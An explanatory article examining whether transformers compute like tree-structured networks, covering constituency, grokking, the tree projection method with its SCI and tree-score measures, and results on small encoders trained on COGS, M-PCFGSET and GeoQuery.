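# Do transformers compute like tree-structured models? The evidence from tree projections, grokking and large language models

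## What does it mean to say that a transformer behaves like a tree-structured model?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns each word of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises those vectors layer by layer, letting words far apart in a sentence influence each other directly. Linguists describe a sentence as words grouped into phrases and phrases grouped into larger phrases, with the meaning of the whole depending on this nesting. A transformer's design doesn't enforce the nesting, but several researchers have reported that transformers trained on language come to work much like a tree-structured model, an older and stricter kind of network that builds a sentence's vector phrase by phrase along a tree. Whether they are right, and about which transformers, depends a good deal on what "work like" means.

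### Constituents, parse trees and tree-structured networks

Linguists call a group of neighbouring words that acts as one unit a constituent. In the sentence "red apples are delicious", the words "red apples" form a constituent. One sign of this is that "they" can replace them and leave the sentence grammatical, while no single word can replace "apples are". Another standard piece of evidence, given in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), is that a whole noun phrase such as "three parties from Brooklyn" can come before the verb "arrive", while "from" on its own cannot.

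"Are delicious" is a constituent too, and it joins with "red apples" to make the sentence. The full nested grouping is the parse tree, which can be written with brackets as [[red apples] [are delicious]]. The grouping matters because the same words can have two trees with different meanings. In "old men and women", everyone is old if the bracketing is [old [men and women]], but only the men are old if it is [[old men] and women].

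A tree-structured network computes along the parse tree. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, use the apples sentence to introduce the idea. Each word has a stored vector, v. A small network, h, takes two vectors and returns one of the same length. The calculation then runs from the words up:

```
g(red apples)    = h( v(red), v(apples) )
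g(are delicious) = h( v(are), v(delicious) )
g(sentence)      = h( g(red apples), g(are delicious) )
```

A tree-structured model computes the vector g for each phrase by applying a function h to the vectors of its two parts, so g(parent) = h(g(left), g(right)). For a single word, g is the stored word vector. The model uses the same h at every parent node. Training adjusts h and the word vectors, while the tree usually comes from an outside source, such as a parser.

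This recursion is very restrictive. The vector for "red apples" depends only on "red" and "apples", not on "delicious" or any other word, so it is identical in "she sold red apples yesterday". "Red" can affect what happens to "delicious" only at the top node, after h has combined "red" and "apples" into a single vector. The advantage is that once a network has learned what to do with "red apples" in one sentence, it can use the same vector in every other sentence.

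Real language doesn't fit a strict tree network perfectly. Murty and colleagues note that idioms, pronouns and ambiguous words need outside context to interpret. A strict tree network has to give "the bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money, and resolve the ambiguity higher in the tree. So it makes sense to ask how closely a tree network approximates a transformer, and which tree that network follows.

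### What self-attention does instead

The central operation of a transformer is self-attention. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, explain it, the network computes each word's new vector as a weighted sum of vectors from the layer below. In their simplified version,

a_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j

where x_j is the current vector of word j and α_ij is the weight that word i puts on it. The network finds the weights by comparing vectors: the more closely a word's vector matches that of word i, by a measure the network has learned, the larger its weight, and the weights for each word add up to one. Several such operations, called heads, run side by side in every layer, and a model may stack anywhere from 12 to 96 layers or more. In a left-to-right language model, j ranges only over word i and the words before it. In an encoder, the type of transformer that reads a whole sentence at once,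 j ranges over all of them.

The purpose of attention is to make each word's vector depend on context. In "the chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" were "wide", "it" would mean the road. Attention lets the vector for "it" draw on both "chicken" and "road", however far back they are.

In the apples sentence, an encoder can therefore mix "delicious" into the vector for "apples" in its first layer, and a left-to-right model can mix "red" into the vector for "delicious". The tree computation includes neither step. But a transformer could also learn weights that let words outside a constituent have little influence on its vectors until its parts have combined, and it would then come close to computing h along a tree. Finding out which happens requires experiments on trained models.

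### Behaviour, representation and computation

"Tree-like" can describe a model's outputs, the contents of its vectors, or the way it builds those vectors. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) distinguish the first two, which they call behaviour and representation.

Whether a transformer behaves like a tree-structured model depends on its outputs. Kulmizev and Nivre use the example "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys", the head of the subject, rather than with the adjacent noun, "cabinet". A researcher gives the model "the keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". If it does so across many such sentences, its behaviour follows a hierarchical rule, meaning one that refers to constituents.

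Representation concerns what the transformer's internal vectors contain. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to recover a sentence's parse tree from those vectors. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the parse tree in some form.

The stronger claim, about computation, is that the transformer builds its vectors roughly as a tree-structured network would, computing each constituent's vector from that constituent's parts with little influence from outside it. Murty and colleagues designed a method called tree projection to test this claim, because good benchmark scores may come from quirks of the dataset. Their account is functional, meaning that it concerns the vectors the transformer produces. The attention weights need not form a tree-like pattern.

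A model can behave like a tree-structured model on many sentences without using a tree. For example, a model that makes every verb agree with the first noun in the sentence gets both "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the key to the cabinets is" right. It fails on "behind the cabinets the key is rusting", where the first noun is not the subject, but a test without such sentences would miss this.

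A model can also represent a linguistic property without using it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require, in considerable part because the word vectors they started from already encoded them. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 pre-trained transformers and found that how easily a parse could be read from a model's vectors did not predict the model's overall score on a test of English grammar.

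Networks whose computation is already known give the clearest separation of behaviour from computation. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained tree-structured networks and sequential ones, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running vector. They trained no transformers. In one task, the networks had to turn a statement into a question. For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, giving "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?". A linear rule, which uses only word order, moves the first auxiliary and gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?". In the other task, the networks had to put a past-tense sentence into the present. The verb in "my zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun.

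McCoy and colleagues trained networks on examples that fit both rules, then tested them on a generalisation set of sentences where the rules disagree. Each score below is the median, over 100 training runs, of the share of these sentences on which the network followed the hierarchical rule.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-structured, correct parse trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |
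| Tree-structured, right-branching trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sequential, plain sentences | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sequential, sentences with parse brackets added | 0.35 | 0.00 |

A right-branching tree splits off one word at a time from the left, as in [red [apples [are delicious]]], regardless of the grammar. Networks that use these trees are fully tree-structured, yet they followed the linear rule almost every time. We can therefore predict very little from knowing that a network computes along a tree unless we also know which tree. The sequential network in the last row received the correct parse as brackets in its input, but it did not prefer the hierarchical rule either.

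Giving a network the correct tree does not force it to follow the hierarchical rule. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues used training data that clearly supported one question rule or the other. Tree-structured networks with correct parses then learned to move the first auxiliary, and sequential networks learned to move the main one. Both chose the right first word 100% of the time. The tree gives a network a preference when the data are ambiguous, but clear data override it. A perfect score on the hierarchical rule therefore does not by itself show how the network arrives at it.

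### Training, testing and grokking

That study uses two kinds of test that recur throughout this subject. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the same kinds as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses kinds that the training data left out, here questions formed from sentences with a relative clause on the subject. The study needs the out-of-distribution test, its generalisation set, because a network that has learned the linear rule can score perfectly on the in-distribution one.

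Whether a model was pre-trained matters just as much. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the data for the task. A pre-trained model has first learned to predict words in a large amount of ordinary text, and may then be trained further on something narrower. A researcher who writes a small artificial training set knows exactly which sentence types it leaves out. It is far harder to know which ones are missing when a model was pre-trained on much of the web, so the same test can mean something different.

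When training stops also matters. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. (One divided by two is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1.) The network received half of all the possible equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to fill in the other half. It got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out equations, it showed very little sign of generalisation until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only at around a million. Power and colleagues used the term grokking for this rise in test performance long after training performance has saturated.

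The thousandfold delay is a deliberately extreme case. To emphasise how late the rise can come, Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for that run, a penalty on large weights that sped up generalisation elsewhere in their experiments. Scarcer data also lengthen the delay. On a task of combining permutations, when the network had 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. The effect is not limited to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks like those where it first appeared.

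Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) extended the term "grokking" to syntax in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, using "structural grokking" for a late shift from the linear to the hierarchical rule. This is only loosely parallel to the grokking that Power and colleagues observed. Their network at first failed on held-out equations from the same distribution as its training data, because it had only memorised the training examples. In the syntax experiments, the network already handles new sentences of familiar types, and the late improvement is on sentences outside the training distribution.

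### Where the claim comes from

The claim in its current form appears in the background section of *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (2025). Nandi, Manning and Murty write there that recent evidence suggests that "pre-trained transformers behave similarly to tree-structured models on certain tasks". "Behave" could refer only to outputs, but their next sentence explains the tree projection method, so they seem to have computation in mind at least as much. They cite the 2022 tree-projection paper and the 2023 structural grokking paper as evidence. Manning and Murty also co-wrote both of those papers.

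Neither study used a pre-trained model for its main results. For the tree-projection paper, Murty and colleagues trained encoders of two to six layers from scratch on three tasks: translating artificial sentences into logical formulas, carrying out nested operations on lists, and turning questions about US geography into database queries. For the grokking paper, they trained language models of two to ten layers, also from scratch, on strings of nested brackets and on the question and tense datasets of McCoy and colleagues, whose sentences come from a grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. Murty and colleagues list as a limitation that all the data in the grokking paper came from artificial grammars. Both papers also use narrower wording than the later summary, referring to transformers "trained on language data". The term "pre-trained" appears only in 2025 and may just be a loose choice of word.

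One experiment in the 2022 paper resembles small-scale pre-training. Murty and colleagues trained encoders to predict hidden words in the sentences of two of their datasets, rather than to produce formulas or queries. Only two of the five encoders became more tree-like, and none had trees that matched the true syntax. Murty and colleagues suggest that a possible reason is the size of the datasets, which were tiny by the standards of real pre-training, so this result is only weak evidence against the claim.

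Nandi and colleagues' own results are ambiguous on this point. They add a penalty during training that pushes each constituent's vector to be independent of the words around it. The penalty raised scores on two suites of grammar tests by 2.6 and 8.1 points for a model trained from scratch, but by only 1.2 and 1.6 points for Sheared Llama, a pre-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters that they trained further. They conjecture that large-scale pre-training had left "unstructured inductive biases" that are hard to rewire, which is nearly the opposite of what they say in their background section. Sheared Llama also scored much higher without the penalty, so it may just have had less room to improve.

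The two cited studies are evidence that a small transformer can become tree-like when its training data come from a small grammar. For a model with billions of parameters, pre-trained on ordinary text, other work would have to show that the model learns hierarchical rules even when its training data also fit non-hierarchical ones, that its outputs depend on the constituents a probe can find in its vectors, and, hardest of all, that it builds the vector for "red apples" from "red" and "apples" with little influence from the rest of the sentence.

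## How can the tree-likeness of a transformer's computation be measured?

The most direct way to test whether a transformer computes like a tree-structured network is to train a tree-structured network to imitate it. If the imitation closely reproduces the transformer's vectors, a bottom-up computation could have produced them. Researchers had already tried this on other kinds of network, but difficulties with the approach led Murty and colleagues to use a different method.

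### Fitting a tree model to given parses

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) describes a general method. It requires the vectors that a network gives to a set of inputs, a tree for each input, and a function for combining vectors, which can be as simple as addition. An optimiser then searches for a vector for each of the smallest parts of the inputs, so that combining these vectors along the trees gives results as close as possible to the network's own vectors. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error.

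The optimiser can also learn the combining function, like h in a tree-structured network. But Andreas proved that if every input has its own tree and the combining function is unrestricted, some function brings the error to zero for any network. That function maps each pair of parts to the vector that the network gave to the whole. So the error is informative only if the researcher restricts the combining function in advance.

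McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, imitated the part of a network that reads the input, using a sum with one term per word. Each term combines a vector for the word with a vector for its role, such as its position from the left or its place in a parse tree. They then replaced that part of the network with the imitation and measured how often the rest still produced the right output. For a sequential network trained to repeat strings of digits, roles that counted from both ends gave over 99% accuracy, and roles that counted only from the right gave 11%. For a tree-based network, only tree positions worked well. The test can therefore distinguish between kinds of structure, though the study included no transformers.

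Both methods need someone to supply the tree. A transformer might group words consistently but differently from the reference parse, in which case it would be tree-like and still fit that parse poorly. Trying every tree isn't feasible, since a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion binary trees.

### Measuring how much a phrase depends on its context

Murty and colleagues avoid this with a method called tree projection. In a tree-structured network, a constituent's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, whatever the tree and combining function. So they look for groups of words whose vectors in the transformer hardly depend on the rest of the sentence, instead of fitting a tree network.

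They compute two vectors for every span, meaning any run of neighbouring words, whether or not it is a constituent. For the contextual vector, they run the transformer on the whole sentence S and add up the final-layer vectors of the words in the span p:

```
v(p in S) = sum of v(w in S) over the words w in p
```

The context-free vector, written ṽ(p), comes from running the transformer again with a mask that stops words in the span from attending to words outside it, then adding up the vectors of the words in the span. The attention weights still add up to one, so the weight that would have gone to outside words goes to words within the span.

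Span contextual invariance, or SCI, is the distance between the two:

```
SCI(S, p) = d( v(p in S), ṽ(p) )      where  d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)
```

Here d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so averaging the word vectors would give the same result as adding them. Despite the name, a low SCI means that the span is invariant.

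The mask has one adjustable setting, the threshold layer. Attention covers the whole sentence up to that layer, and the mask applies after it. Murty and colleagues call this a T-shaped mask. If the threshold is zero, the mask covers every layer and words outside the span have no influence on it. If the threshold is higher, information from outside can enter the span in the early layers, and SCI measures only the influence that arrives later. A threshold at the top layer would leave nothing masked, so every distance would be 0.

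### From distances to a tree

A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 spans, so there are 10 for four words and 210 for twenty. The SCI values of all the spans go into a table that parsing researchers call a chart. The tree projection is the binary tree whose constituents have the lowest total SCI. Standard parsing algorithms can find it without listing every tree, because the best tree for a long span contains the best trees for its two parts.

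Take "red apples are delicious", with the following invented distances:

| Span | SCI (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| red apples | 0.10 |
| apples are | 0.45 |
| are delicious | 0.15 |
| red apples are | 0.40 |
| apples are delicious | 0.35 |
| each single word | 0 |
| the whole sentence | 0 |

The whole sentence always has a distance of 0, because there is nothing outside it to mask. Single words in a real transformer would have distances above 0, but every tree contains every word, so they would raise all the sums equally. Four words have five binary trees:

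| Tree | Sum |
| --- | --- |
| [[red apples] [are delicious]] | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| [[[red apples] are] delicious] | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |
|  delicious] | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| [red [[apples are] delicious]] | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 |
| [red [apples [are delicious]]] | 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50 |

The tree projection is [[red apples] [are delicious]]. It matches the parse tree here only because the invented numbers make it do so.

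In their experiments, Murty and colleagues used a faster, greedy procedure. It starts from the whole sentence, picks the split whose two parts have the lowest total SCI, and then does the same inside each part. In the example, the total is 0.35 for splitting after "red", 0.25 after "apples" and 0.40 after "are", so the procedure splits after "apples" and finds the best tree. It would miss the best tree if the distance for "red apples" were 0.30 instead of 0.10. The total for splitting after "apples" would then be 0.45, so the procedure would split after "red" first and end with a tree whose total SCI is 0.50, although the balanced tree has a total of 0.45.

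### Tree score and bracketing F1

The tree score is how much lower the cost of the best tree is than the average cost of all binary trees, averaged over the sentences in a dataset:

```
tree score = average over S of [ mean over all T of SCI(S, T)  −  SCI(S, best T) ]
```

In the example, the five sums have a mean of 0.58, so the tree score is 0.58 − 0.25 = 0.33.

An encoder that ignores context and looks up a fixed vector for each word shows why the tree score subtracts the best sum from the mean. Masking doesn't change this encoder's vectors, so every distance is 0, and so is the sum for every tree. The best sum alone would make the encoder look perfectly tree-like, but its tree score is 0 − 0 = 0.

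In one sense it is perfectly tree-like, since a tree network that only adds vectors would reproduce it exactly along any tree. It scores 0 because no tree fits it better than any other. The tree score therefore measures how strongly a transformer favours one tree, not how closely that tree fits. If all the invented distances doubled, the best tree would fit worse, with a sum of 0.50 instead of 0.25, but the tree score would rise from 0.33 to 0.66. When the score rises during training, the constituents of the best tree may have become less dependent on context, or the other spans may have become more dependent on it.

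The scale of the distances also complicates comparisons between models. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (Liu and Neubig, 2022) points out that the vectors of pre-trained language models tend to cluster in a narrow cone, so even unrelated phrases have a high cosine similarity. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing each distance by the distance to a randomly chosen phrase. The tree score has no such correction, so a model whose vectors are bunched together could get a low score even if it clearly favoured one tree.

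Murty and colleagues' greedy program estimates the average over random trees while it builds the tree. At each node, it draws one split at random and records how much larger that split's penalty is than the chosen one's. In the apples sentence, only the top node offers a choice. The three splits there have an average penalty of 0.33 (that this equals the tree score is a coincidence), and the chosen one has a penalty of 0.25, so the program would return about 0.08, far below the 0.33 that the formula gives. The program leaves out the further bad splits that a random tree would contain below a bad split. A trend in one result may well show up in the other, but their values are not comparable.

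Bracketing F1 measures how closely the tree projection matches a reference parse. Precision, P, is the share of the projection's constituents that are also in the reference parse. Recall, R, is the share of the reference parse's constituents that are also in the projection. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If the tree projection had been [red [apples [are delicious]]], its constituents would be "apples are delicious" and "are delicious", leaving aside the single words and the whole sentence, which all trees share. The reference parse has "red apples" and "are delicious". Only "are delicious" is in both, so P and R are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5.

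English parse trees tend to branch to the right, which makes a high F1 easier to get. On the artificial English sentences that Murty and colleagues used, a tree that always branches right scores 75.2 out of 100, and random trees score 44.9. A transformer's F1 should be compared with these baselines. A transformer could also have a high tree score but a low F1 if it strongly favoured a grammatically wrong tree.

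### Why the sums limit the error of a tree network

So far, the method has found spans that don't depend much on context, but it hasn't produced a tree network. Theorem 1 of Murty and colleagues supplies the connection. For a tree network g and a choice of tree for each sentence, they define the error as the total distance between g's vector and the transformer's contextual vector, over every constituent of every sentence. They then prove that the best tree network, with the best trees, has an error no larger than the summed SCI of the cheapest trees:

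```
min over g, T of  Σ_S Σ_{p in T(S)} d( g(p), v(p in S) )   ≤   Σ_S min over T(S) of SCI(S, T(S))
```

With the invented distances, we can tell without training a tree network that one exists that would imitate the transformer on the apples sentence with a total error of at most 0.25.

The proof constructs a tree network that achieves the bound. Once each sentence has been assigned a tree, a large enough network can output exactly the transformer's context-free vector for every constituent, because each span has only one such vector and the network can store them all. For any constituent, the distance between this network's vector and the transformer's contextual vector is the SCI, by definition. The network's total error is therefore the summed SCI of the chosen trees, and the best network for those trees has at most this error. This holds for any choice of trees, including the tree with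 the lowest summed SCI for each sentence, which gives the theorem.

The bound can be loose, because some other vector might imitate the transformer better than the context-free one. Suppose "red apples" appears in two sentences, and its contextual vectors point 20 degrees to either side of some middle direction. A tree network has to use the same vector in both sentences. Its best choice is the middle direction, at a cosine distance of 0.06 from each contextual vector. But if the context-free vector lies 60 degrees from the middle, in the same plane, its distances are 0.23 and 0.83. The SCI values add up to 1.06, although a tree network could reduce the total error to 0.12. A high SCI is therefore weaker evidence against tree-likeness than a low SCI is for it.

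Murty and colleagues rule this case out by also assuming that the context-free vector of every span is the best single substitute for all its contextual vectors. Under cosine distance, this means it must point in the same direction as the average of the contextual vectors after each is scaled to length one. No tree network can then do better than the one in the proof, so the bound becomes an equality, and the trees with the smallest total distance are exactly those used by the tree network that best imitates the transformer.

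Nothing in a transformer's design guarantees this, and the transformer is not trained with the mask. Murty and colleagues therefore checked the assumption on randomly chosen spans. The distance between the context-free vector and the best single vector eventually fell below 0.05 on two of their three datasets, but not on the dataset of nested list operations. The bound still applies to that dataset, but the tree with the lowest summed SCI may not be the one that lets a tree network imitate the transformer most closely.

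### Invariance without a combining rule

The tree network in the proof is in effect a lookup table, because it can store a vector for every span in the dataset. This is the freedom Andreas warned about. A low SCI shows that a constituent's vector is largely independent of its surroundings, but not that any simple rule derives it from the vectors of its parts.

For example, a transformer might give "red apples" and "green apples" two unrelated vectors, each stable from sentence to sentence. Its tree score could be as high as that of a transformer that builds both phrases by one rule. The two transformers would differ on a new phrase such as "purple apples", because only the second has a rule that covers it.

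The method also can't show what rule the transformer uses to combine spans. It forms a span's contextual vector by summing over the span's words, so the vector of the whole sentence always equals the sum of the vectors of its two parts, wherever the split falls and whatever the transformer has computed. This holds for every tree, so only the comparison with the masked runs can favour one tree over another. The contextual and masked vectors both come from the final layer, so comparing them can't establish whether the transformer computed a representation of "red apples" before one of the whole sentence.

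Liu and Neubig tested for a simple rule directly. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English text, and ran each phrase and its two parts separately through four pre-trained transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They then tried several formulas for predicting the vector of the whole phrase from those of its parts. In most cases the best was

```
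r(whole) ≈ a · r(left part) + b · r(right part) + c
```

where a and b are two numbers and c is a fixed vector, all three learned from the data. For BERT, a was 12 and b was 20, and the right-hand part tended to get the larger weight in the other models too. A small neural network, which could have learned a more complicated rule, generally did no better.

That is some evidence of a simple combining rule in pre-trained models. If the formula captured how meanings combine, it should do worse on idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. But when Liu and Neubig had people rate how far the meaning of each of 1,001 idioms and matched ordinary phrases came from its parts, the ratings mostly didn't correspond to how well the formula worked.

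They ran the phrases outside any sentence, so their test doesn't measure whether "red apples" keeps its vector when other words surround it. Tree projection measures this effect of context but not the combining rule, which their test does cover. A transformer would have to pass both tests before we could say that it builds phrases the way a tree-structured network with a simple h does.

### The threshold layer and reference parses

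Murty and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised and parameter-free, and in principle it is, since neither computing the distances nor finding the tree with the smallest total distance uses a reference parse. In their experiments, however, they chose each model's threshold layer by its bracketing F1, which does require reference parses. They report that tuning this layer often gave significantly better trees.

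Using reference parses to choose the threshold is a small amount of supervision. Each encoder has at most six layers, so there are only a handful of thresholds to choose from, and the choice can't introduce a parse tree into the results. It does favour a higher F1, though. Someone studying material without reference parses would have to pick the threshold some other way, and that is the material for which a method that needs no parses would be most useful.

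A threshold above zero also weakens the link with Theorem 1, whose guarantee strictly covers only a threshold of zero. The proof requires each span to have a single context-free vector. If outside words can influence "red apples" in the early layers, its supposedly context-free vector changes from one sentence to the next, and no tree network can output a vector for a span that depends on the surrounding sentence.

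It may still make sense to allow some early mixing. A transformer might use the first layer to determine whether "bank" relates to rivers or money, then combine phrases along a tree from there on. A threshold of one would reveal the tree where a threshold of zero might obscure it. But the claim would then be only that the later layers are tree-like, not the whole computation.

### Vectors rather than attention patterns

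Attention can cross constituent boundaries without making the vectors any less tree-like. A head can put a lot of weight on a word outside the constituent and still add almost nothing to the result if the vector it retrieves is close to zero. A later layer can also cancel what an earlier one added. Murty and colleagues allow for such transformers, but they hold that if attention did follow a tree, the vectors would fit a tree network too.

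Attention weights that spread across a whole sentence are therefore not evidence against tree-likeness in this sense. A high tree score also doesn't show which heads or layers block the effect of the outside words.

### Left-to-right models

Murty and colleagues designed the method for encoders. In a left-to-right language model, words can't attend to later words, so the mask only blocks attention to words before the span. Nandi and colleagues, who work with left-to-right models, describe SCI as a comparison with a run that masks everything before the span.

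A span that starts at the first word then has nothing to mask, so its SCI is 0 whatever the model does. In the apples example, the distances for "red apples" and "red apples are" would both drop to 0. The tree [[[red apples] are] delicious] would have a total distance of 0, compared with 0.15 for the correct tree. The tree score would rise to 0.38, even though the first tree is unrelated to the grammar.

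This result doesn't depend on the invented numbers. In a tree that always branches left, every constituent longer than one word starts at the beginning of the sentence. Single words add the same amount to all trees, so no other tree can have a lower sum. An exact search for the tree with the lowest sum would return the left-branching one for any sentence and any left-to-right model, unless another tree ties with it.

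The greedy procedure can avoid this result because it compares single words with longer spans. If "delicious" on its own had a distance of 0.30, cutting it off first would add 0.30, while splitting before "are" would add only 0.15, so the procedure would find the correct tree. At the top of the sentence, it selects the final span that depends least on the words before it, which may be sensible to measure. But the result no longer approximates the minimum in Theorem 1. This issue matters for the structural grokking study, which applied a tree score to language models. Such scores aren't directly comparable with those of encoders.

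Nandi and colleagues use a different score, which they built for left-to-right models as the basis of their training penalty. In these models, the vector at the last word of a span represents everything the model has read so far. The score measures how close this vector is to perpendicular to the vector of the word before the span, and adds the same measure for the vector of the word after the span compared with that of the span's last word. The score runs from 0 to 2, and a higher value means the span is more independent of its context. One ordinary run of the model gives the scores for all spans, whereas SCI needs extra runs with masks.

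In an ordinary 16-layer language model that Nandi and colleagues trained on news text, constituents averaged 0.66 on this score and other spans averaged 0.65. When they trained with their penalty, the averages were 1.29 and 0.98. So the score barely separates constituents from other spans unless the model is trained to separate them. SCI could still give a different result for the same model, because two vectors can be far from right angles even when changing the words behind either one would leave the other unchanged.

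## What did that measurement find in transformers trained on small tasks?

Murty and colleagues first tried tree projection on eight small encoders. Each encoder turned an input string into vectors, and a second network, the decoder, generated an answer from those vectors.

### Three tasks and eight encoders

In each task, the right output depends on how the parts of the input nest.

| Task | Example input | Correct output | Training examples |
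| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COGS | A cookie was blessed | `cookie(x1) AND bless.theme(x3, x1)` | 24,115 |
| M-PCFGSET | `copy interleave_second reverse shift H13 C19 H9 O20` | `H9 H13 O20 C19` | 65,734 |
| GeoQuery | What is the population density of Wyoming? | `(A, (_density(B, A), _const(B, _stateid(wyoming))))` | 434 |

COGS pairs sentences from an artificial grammar of English with logical forms. In the table's logical form, with words numbered from zero, word 1 refers to a cookie and word 3 refers to the act of blessing it.

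The M-PCFGSET inputs are nested commands on lists. Every list in the input has two items, so the example contains [H13 C19] and [H9 O20]. "Shift" swaps the items of the first list and "reverse" swaps them back. "Interleave_second" then merges the two lists, starting with the second, and "copy" changes nothing. Murty and colleagues adapted the task from an older dataset, removing the commas between lists so that the transformer would have to infer where each list ends. They also replaced two operations that threw a list away, because sentences almost never discard a constituent.

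In GeoQuery, the task with geography questions, the database query in the table looks up A, the density of B, where B is Wyoming.

Murty and colleagues trained encoders of two, four and six layers from scratch, always with a two-layer decoder so that the encoder would do most of the sentence processing. They trained for 100,000 steps on COGS, 300,000 on M-PCFGSET and 50,000 on GeoQuery. The six-layer GeoQuery encoder quickly overfitted and failed to generalise, so they left it out. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 500 to 2,000 steps and computed the tree score and bracketing F1 of each one.

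### Changes during training

The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight encoders, all but the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. F1 rose in all six encoders trained on COGS and M-PCFGSET, so the trees they favoured moved closer to the reference parses. The trees favoured by the GeoQuery encoders did not, although the two-layer encoder came to favour certain trees more strongly.

The next table shows how close the others got. It gives F1 on new in-distribution examples, at the checkpoint with the best F1 on the training examples.

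| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Always right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Always left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |

The tree projections beat random trees on every task. Murty and colleagues also point out that the projections beat right-branching trees on COGS. But the margin is only 0.4 points, and right-branching trees beat the projections by 12 and 22 points on the other two tasks.

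The tree score still rises, but the evidence that the encoders learned the correct syntax is weaker. An encoder could reach an F1 of about 75 on COGS by learning much of the grammar, or by mostly grouping words to the right. It would help to know how often the tree projections contain the constituents that right-branching trees miss, such as "a cookie" at the start of the example sentence.

### Comparison with a probe

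Murty and colleagues also trained a probe, a one-layer transformer decoder, to output the reference parse from the encoder's vectors. For the four-layer encoders, the probe's F1 levelled off after about 4,000 steps of encoder training on COGS and 50,000 on M-PCFGSET. The F1 of the tree projections improved more gradually and for longer. On M-PCFGSET, the tree projections were also more accurate than the probe's trees, even though only the probe was trained on reference parses.

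They conclude that probing is less effective at uncovering hidden tree structure, but the two methods may measure different things. A probe can succeed as soon as the vectors contain the parse in some readable form, while the F1 of the tree projection rises only when the right spans become less dependent on context than the alternatives. An encoder might well store information about the parse early and only later organise its vectors around it. The tree projections' better result on M-PCFGSET is also less impressive than it sounds, because they reached only 46.5 there, so the probe must have been quite poor.

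### Adding noise to single words

If an encoder computes along a tree, a word's vector should depend more on the other words in its constituent than on words outside it. Murty and colleagues tested this by adding a little random noise to one word's input vector at a time and measuring how far another word's final vector moved. In "red apples are delicious", for example, they would compare the effect on "apples" of adding noise to "red", which is in the same constituent, with the effect of adding it to "are", which is outside it. The two words are equally close to "apples", which matters because nearby words may influence each other more whatever the grammar.

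The test used 500 inputs from each task, with constituents taken from the tree projections. In six of the eight encoders, noise inside the constituent moved the word's vector significantly more than noise outside it. When the constituents came from random trees instead, the two kinds of noise had similar effects.

We should expect some agreement, since tree projection selects spans whose vectors change little when a mask hides the words outside. The noise test is still a useful check because it leaves attention across the whole sentence in place, whereas the mask puts the encoder in a situation that never arose in training. If the trees were only a side effect of masking, they shouldn't predict the effects of noise. But the test measures only relative influence, so an encoder can pass it even if words outside the constituent have a large effect, as long as those inside have a larger one.

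### The link to generalisation

One reason to care whether a transformer is tree-like is compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar words in combinations that were not in the training data. A tree-structured network should do well at this because it reuses its phrase vectors. COGS and GeoQuery both include test sets for compositional generalisation.

Murty and colleagues trained the four-layer model five times on each of these two tasks, which at their saving intervals gives about 500 checkpoints per task. For every checkpoint they computed the tree score, F1, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the compositional test set. They calculated rank correlations between these measures, which are 1 when the checkpoints fall in the same order on both measures and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On both tasks, the tree score and F1 each correlated more strongly with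 compositional accuracy than in-distribution accuracy did. They left out M-PCFGSET because in-distribution accuracy predicts generalisation perfectly there, so a tree measure could not predict it better.

They suggest picking the checkpoint with the highest tree score when several have similar in-distribution accuracy and no compositional test set is available. This only requires tree scores to correlate with generalisation. It is much less clear whether being tree-like causes better generalisation.

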